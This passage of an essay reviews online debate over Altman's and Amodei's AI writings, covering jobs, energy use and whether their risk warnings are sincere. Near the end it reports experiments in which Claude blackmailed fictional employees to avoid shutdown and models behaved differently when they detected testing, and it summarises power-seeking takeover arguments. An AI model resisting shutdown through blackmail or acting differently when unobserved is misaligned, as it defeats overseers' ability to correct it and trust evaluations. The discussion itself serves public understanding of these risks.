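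Others in the thread thought the disruption would be small or slow. One saw a major effect on how people build software but only incremental effects in almost every other industry. Even in software, this user wrote, programmers could now do a month of routine database work in a couple of days, but the work itself was the same as before. The user expected the economy to grow much as forecasters had projected ten years earlier. Another recalled that after a 2007 contest for self-driving cars, drivers had seemed likely to lose their jobs within five to eight years. Nearly two decades later, only Waymo ran highly autonomous cars in the United States, and only in a few places. This user worried that legislators, who have white-collar jobs themselves, would prepare too early for a world without work and neglect retraining and hospital staffing.

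The driving example is a good reason to be wary of predicted dates, but a self-driving car has to handle every odd thing that happens on a road, and a mistake can kill someone. The entry-level office jobs Amodei was talking about are safer to hand to an imperfect AI, because a manager usually checks the work.

So far, national statistics support the users who expected little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (November 2026) estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The investment is enormous, but most of the money goes on imports, which add nothing to GDP. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the gain was about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Altman had written in 2025 that scientists were telling him they were two or three times as productive, but economists would not be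 debating whether such gains exist if they had spread through the workforce.

Amodei's five to ten years begin only once powerful AI exists, so Furman's figures can't refute his forecast. The figures also don't prove that the young commenter is safe, because a company that hires fewer graduates could do them a lot of harm without much effect on GDP.

### Who would get the benefits

Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Cheap access would help people as consumers, but it would not replace a salary. A paralegal can use the same AI as the law firm, but the firm may no longer need the paralegal.

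In the thread about Vinge's essay, one user argued that asking who can afford things makes no sense once robots can build robots, an idea that Altman also raised in 2025. The user calculated that if a 100-kilogram set of robots doubled every nine months, it would turn the whole Moon into robots in about 52 years, or 69 doublings. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nothing runs short along the way, and the bottleneck argument is that something would. Another user replied that land would still be scarce, and that somebody had to explain how people without incomes would pay for what the robots made. A third feared that whoever held power might see no point in keeping the rest of humanity around. Someone less worried about billionaires pointed out that AI already had many competitors and open-source versions, and expected the same of robots.

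The user "allegedly" jokingly asked in the MetaFilter thread *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* why Amodei's country of geniuses wouldn't spend its time on pornographic chatbots and swindling pensioners. The question has a serious side, because whoever pays for the computers decides what the geniuses work on. Another user there, who had spent fifteen years in international development, disputed Amodei's claim that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without philanthropy. This user wrote that donors help extend coverage to places with too few customers to pay for the towers. A cure could meet the same problem in places with too few paying patients.

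Amodei is less sure that AI will reduce poverty than that it will advance biology, because intelligence can't overcome corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments as readily as it can solve scientific problems. He says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched developed countries and did little for the rest. To address domestic inequality, he has since proposed a progressive tax, either general or aimed at the large profits he expects AI companies to make. According to Fortune, he tells billionaires that if they don't support a good version of the tax, they will get a bad one designed by a mob.

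### Energy and water

In the October 2024 thread about the Atlantic article, the users pj_mukh, baking and weebull disagreed about AI's use of energy and water. Eight months later, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second, and 0.000085 gallons of water, about a fifteenth of a teaspoon.

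If Altman's figures are right, individual users have little reason to feel guilty. Someone who asked 100 questions a day would use about 12 kilowatt-hours in a year, less than a typical American home uses in half a day, and would take almost four months to use a gallon of water. A billion queries a day would need about 14 megawatts of continuous power and about 85,000 gallons of water a day.

But Altman did not say how he calculated the figures, which model they describe or whether they include the energy used to train it. An average for chatbot queries in 2025 is also little help in estimating what AI agents use when they work for hours on a single task. And a small amount per query can still add up to a very large total, which is what matters to people who share a power grid or a water supply with a data centre. *Where Sam Altman Gets It Terribly Wrong* predicts a Jevons paradox, where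 greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. Altman seems to expect much the same, since he wants intelligence "too cheap to meter" and also says the world must build far more chips and power supply to provide it.

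## Whether the two leaders' words on risk can be believed

Altman and Amodei both say AI could do great harm, and both run companies that build it. Some Hacker News users took the warnings seriously and asked why the companies keep building it. Others thought the warnings were another way to sell AI. Outside the site, people who worry about human extinction complained that neither man was warning loudly enough.

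### What each man has said

Altman's tone has changed a great deal. In the 2014 post that Hacker News users discussed in March 2026, he wrote that the best outcome he could think of was for computers to get really good at doing and people to get really good at thinking. He was far more alarmed by February 2015, months before OpenAI launched, when he wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a sequel, he asked governments to regulate it.

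By June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected living through the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". He still warned that a small misalignment could do a lot of damage across hundreds of millions of users, and that "some things will go really wrong". But his example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes, and he did not mention extinction. Ars Technica took the essay's thesis to be that AI is "all upside". That is unfair to Altman, who did describe risks, but the essay leaves nearly that impression.

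In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote a less soothing post. He said that the "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that not everything would go well.

Amodei has been steadier about the danger. In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause harm by accident. *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about benefits, but in January 2026 Amodei published a much longer companion, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which covers five dangers:

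- AI systems could act on goals of their own, against people's wishes.
- Individuals could use AI to kill on a huge scale, above all with biological weapons.
- A government or company could use AI to seize power.
- AI could put large numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth.
- Very fast progress could cause harms that nobody has foreseen.

He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

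Amodei did change his view of how much governments should do. In January he favoured starting with transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety practices and test results, and adding stronger rules only if stronger evidence of danger appeared. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government action was at least a year behind the technology. He now wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

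### Altman's words and OpenAI's conduct

Commenters who distrusted Altman mostly cited his conduct and seldom the shift in his writing since 2015. In the March 2026 thread on his 2014 post, trilogic thought Altman had "nailed it" and was ready to reconsider him. 9dev advised against it, calling Altman smart but greedy and a compulsive liar, and another user asked whether that made him any different from other chief executives. mpalmer quoted the line about people getting really good at thinking, described colleagues who had stopped thinking and let AI do their work badly, and concluded that Altman and his friends were lying when they said they wanted anything else. The colleagues' behavior is evidence of how AI affects people, but very weak evidence of Altman's intentions.

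A May 2025 thread on a New Yorker article, "Can Sam Altman Be Trusted with the Future?", drew only 17 points, and several users answered with the old joke that the answer to any question in a headline is no. andy_ppp asked the more useful question of whether anyone could be trusted with potentially unlimited power, since even people with good intentions favour their own biases. That question can be answered without knowing what Altman privately thinks, and he agrees in his own essay that no person or company should control too much of superintelligence.

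The attack on Altman's house produced the longest argument about his sincerity. Many users in the April 2026 thread condemned the violence, though some made excuses for it. In his post, Altman listed his beliefs, among them that "power cannot be too concentrated" and that the world must get safety right. ryan_n thought the post was well written but found this part "extraordinarily hard to believe" given what Altman had done over the previous five years. probably_wrong pointed to a story from the same day about OpenAI backing a law that would limit its liability if AI enabled mass deaths or financial disasters.

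0xy defended the law by comparing OpenAI to a shop that sells an axe to a murderer, arguing that the shop should be liable only if it knew what the buyer had planned. This argument is weaker for AI companies because OpenAI can test its models for dangerous uses before it sells them and can monitor how customers use them afterwards. Its chief executive has also been telling the public for years that the product could be dangerous.

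SpicyLemonZest thought it was good for powerful executives to say they don't want too much power, even if they don't mean it, because this makes it easier for everyone else to impose limits. tyre thought Altman's words were meant to prevent limits by making people trust him enough not to impose them. When SpicyLemonZest cited a new OpenAI policy paper, tyre replied that OpenAI's commitments in it amounted to an email address for feedback, some research grants and a workshop, and that the company was quietly lobbying against specific rules. If tyre is right about the lobbying, it is much better evidence of whether Altman can be believed than his tone is.

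### Comments that compare the two

Few commenters compared the men directly, and those who did disagreed. In the April thread, hungryhobbit attacked Altman for taking a military contract that, hungryhobbit said, Anthropic had lost by refusing to help with mass surveillance and killing. raslah believed Altman's post and thought Anthropic was the dangerous company because it had withheld its Mythos model from the public. In the June 2026 thread on Amodei's policy essay, raincole joked that the "open" in OpenAI turned out to mean "opener than Anthropic", and SilverElfin accused both companies of seeking regulation because they had no lasting advantage over competitors. A user in the *Abundant Intelligence* thread thought both were chasing money with "fantasy futures".

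Nearly all of these comparisons are about the companies' behaviour. They aren't evidence that Hacker News trusts the worried executive and distrusts the cheerful one.

### "He'd put the brakes on his company"

In the January 2026 Hacker News thread about *The Adolescence of Technology*, one commenter dismissed the essay as "obviously bullshit". If Amodei were really worried, the commenter wrote, "he'd put the brakes on his company", or would never have started it. The commenter was inferring Amodei's beliefs from his actions, as lolinder did with Altman in arguing that he was preparing to leave.

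The argument holds only if Anthropic could lower the risk by stopping alone, a premise the commenter left out. If the danger would be the same or worse without Anthropic, someone who fears it could reasonably keep going.

Amodei thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that stopping its development, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". If one company doesn't build it, he says, others will "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. In the April thread, llbbdd defended Altman the same way, calling it deluded to think he could switch off the machines and end the matter.

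He is probably right about Anthropic alone. OpenAI and Google both had models of similar strength in late 2026. In the June thread, slopinthebag wrote that Chinese models were catching up too, at a much lower price. Followers learn from leaders, so the others might slow down a little if Anthropic stopped, but probably not by much.

Every AI company can use the reply, though. If five companies each carry on because the other four would, all five race, even if all of them would rather go slower. Only a rule that binds everyone can fix that, and mitthrowaway2 called for one in a sharper version of the objection in the June thread. This user agreed that AI threatens society, wrote, "I act on this by not developing world-leading AI models", and asked whether Amodei would support restrictions and taxes on data centre construction to slow the pace. TobyTheCamel answered that another company would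 take Anthropic's place, and that Amodei's reluctance to back measures against his own interests didn't make his points wrong.

TobyTheCamel is right that a self-interested man can say true things. But "others would build it" doesn't work as an argument against a tax that every American company would pay. Only the second half of Amodei's reply, about authoritarian countries, addresses such a tax. He plans to deny those countries advanced chips for a few years and let the democracies "spend" the lead on building AI more carefully. He says China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, which would be a lead worth having. But jdw64 pointed out in the June thread that shutting China out of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming AI chips, had already led to a Chinese rival called CANN.

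BrenBarn complained in the same thread that AI executives never seriously consider doing less of what they do. This is a better objection than the demand to stop. In his reply, Amodei explains why Anthropic stays in the race, but not why it needs to lead, when each new model it releases gives its competitors a reason to hurry. He could say that leading gives him more influence over rules and safety practices. That may be true, but as the head of a leading company he also has an interest in believing it.

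### China, the United States and voluntary action

The case against slowing down depends heavily on authoritarian rivals, so it matters whether Amodei describes them fairly. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups he fears might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. A commenter in the January thread found it "astounding" that he condemned China so explicitly yet glossed over the United States. Another liked the essay but objected to its framing of "we, the good guys" against China and Russia.

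The first commenter overstates this a little. Amodei says that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate", and suggests that a constitutional amendment might be needed. But he doesn't name those democracies, whereas he names China and describes what its government has done. In the June thread, jampekka, a European, wasn't sure which side of Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies the United States was meant to be on.

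Another commenter in January objected that Amodei relied too much on companies acting voluntarily. The commenter thought Amodei spent five to ten times as many words on the problems with regulation, and asked for past examples of companies that had hurt their own profits to spare society. The question is good, but Amodei concedes much of the point later in the same essay, where he writes that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best behave well, and that "the only solution is legislation".

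When Amodei proposed stricter legislation in June, critics accused him of regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules written that hold back its competitors. thewebguyd thought Anthropic wanted testing to be so expensive that no open model could get through it. FergusArgyll asked how this would work, since the rules would apply only to models that were already very expensive to train. thayne answered that the cost may fall, that the rules could stop a competitor from releasing its model for anyone to download, and that Anthropic would probably help design tests that suited its own models. The last two points are hard to dismiss. tptacek replied to another critic that companies in any regulated industry propose rules, and that a healthy political process can cope with this.

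The US government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the commenter Imnimo felt much less sympathy for the company now that Amodei wanted to give the same government power to block models. Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism, but he would rely heavily on it.

Both essays also had admirers. One user called *The Adolescence of Technology* the most important article on the site in a while. Another found its ideas about jobs and wealth "quite refreshing" and hoped other AI companies would follow. In June, patcon thought commenters were so attached to having AI that they couldn't imagine someone wanting to restrict it for good reasons. He or she asked sarcastically whether Oppenheimer had feared the spread of nuclear weapons because he wanted the profits for himself.

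### The complaint that both men understate the danger

The usual accusation on Hacker News was that Amodei exaggerates the dangers of advanced AI. On LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed those dangers for many years, the complaint was that he plays them down. One post there, *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, argues that even his best case is alarming, because a data centre full of AIs smarter than their operators might escape human control, or bad actors might seize and use it.

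Altman's essay got a similar response. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts, then accused him of trying to convince people that everything will be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". He had described the reception of Amodei's essay more mildly in *AI #86* (2024), as "much agreement, some notes of caution".

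Much of this dispute is about the word "default". The classic argument for expecting disaster is that companies train AI to achieve many different goals, and power and resources help with nearly all of them. The AI therefore learns to seek power in general, and once it is capable enough, it takes power from people.

Amodei thinks this argument about incentives is too vague to count as proof. In his experience, AI models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. They pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and later training selects among these. He still thinks a model could go badly wrong by picking up a paranoid or violent personality, or by taking a moral idea to a murderous extreme. He therefore calls misalignment a real risk, but not an inevitable one or, from first principles, even a probable one.

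This is a serious answer, but it is less reassuring than it seems. If nobody can predict from theory whether a model will turn out well, safety depends on testing. But Amodei admits that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested.

That admission also supports an objection to the June essay from Alex Amadori (2026) of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence. Amadori wrote that the essay "gestures vaguely" at loss of control, and that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI and not just its deployment. A dangerous model already exists by the time it is tested for release, and it may pass if it can detect the test. Amadori is too harsh in saying that Amodei's proposal doesn't address catastrophic risks,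 since it covers loss of control and AI that automates AI research. But a government that can only block a release can do little about a model that a company is already using internally.

### Whether a warning can be marketing

Saying that a product could end civilisation can help its maker by signalling to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful and by preparing the public for rules that might keep competitors out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations of both motives on the day the June essay came out, and commenters made them. esperent argued that the head of a company about to sell shares has such strong incentives that people should view everything he does as serving the sale.

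Some evidence suggests that Amodei's warnings are more than marketing. Fortune noted that he has been making them for years, and the 2016 paper shows that he was worried about AI accidents long before he had his own company to promote. By the same standard, Altman's 2015 warning also looks sincere, whereas his later reassurance came when he had something to sell. Amodei also reports findings that a salesman would probably leave out, such as that Claude, in experiments, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were going to shut it down. That finding could worry companies that are about to give Claude access to their email, although a cynic could say that it also makes Claude sound clever.

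Amodei has no way to clear himself of some of the accusations. Commenters say he can't really be worried if Anthropic sells a powerful model, but when it holds one back as too dangerous, thewebguyd calls that marketing. A useful test has to distinguish a sincere person from a salesman, and commenters in the April and June threads proposed several.

| Proposed test | How well it would work |
|---|---|
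| Altman gives up some of his power | Well, since a man who only wanted power would refuse |
| Altman runs OpenAI as a cooperative | Partly; it tests greed better than concern about safety |
| OpenAI slows down for safety | Fairly well, though a sincere man might refuse if rivals kept going |
| AI companies donate ten years of revenue | Badly; they couldn't pay for staff or computers |
| Amodei promises never to back limits on open or Chinese models | Badly; anyone who feared misuse would refuse |

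Amodei says that he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, greed becomes a weaker explanation for what he says, though he could still want influence. He also says that Anthropic kept criticising government policy despite warnings that this would hurt the company. But he adds that the company's value rose more than sixfold that year, so the criticism can't have cost it much.

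Even if Amodei is sincere, he could be wrong about which rules would help. The commenter observationist replied to the June essay by quoting C. S. Lewis, who thought the worst tyrants might be those who honestly believe they are helping the people they oppress.

rootusrootus expected Anthropic to keep up the alarm at least until it had finished selling shares to the public. If Amodei's warnings fade after the share sale while the technology keeps improving, rootusrootus will have had a point.

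Lobbying is a better test, because a company can ask for strict rules in public and weaker ones in private. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its proposals, which include letting the government block models that present "unacceptable risks". Since strict rules could also hold back competitors, spending money on them is weak evidence of sincerity by itself. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic kept lobbying for that power when the government was about to block one of Anthropic's own models.
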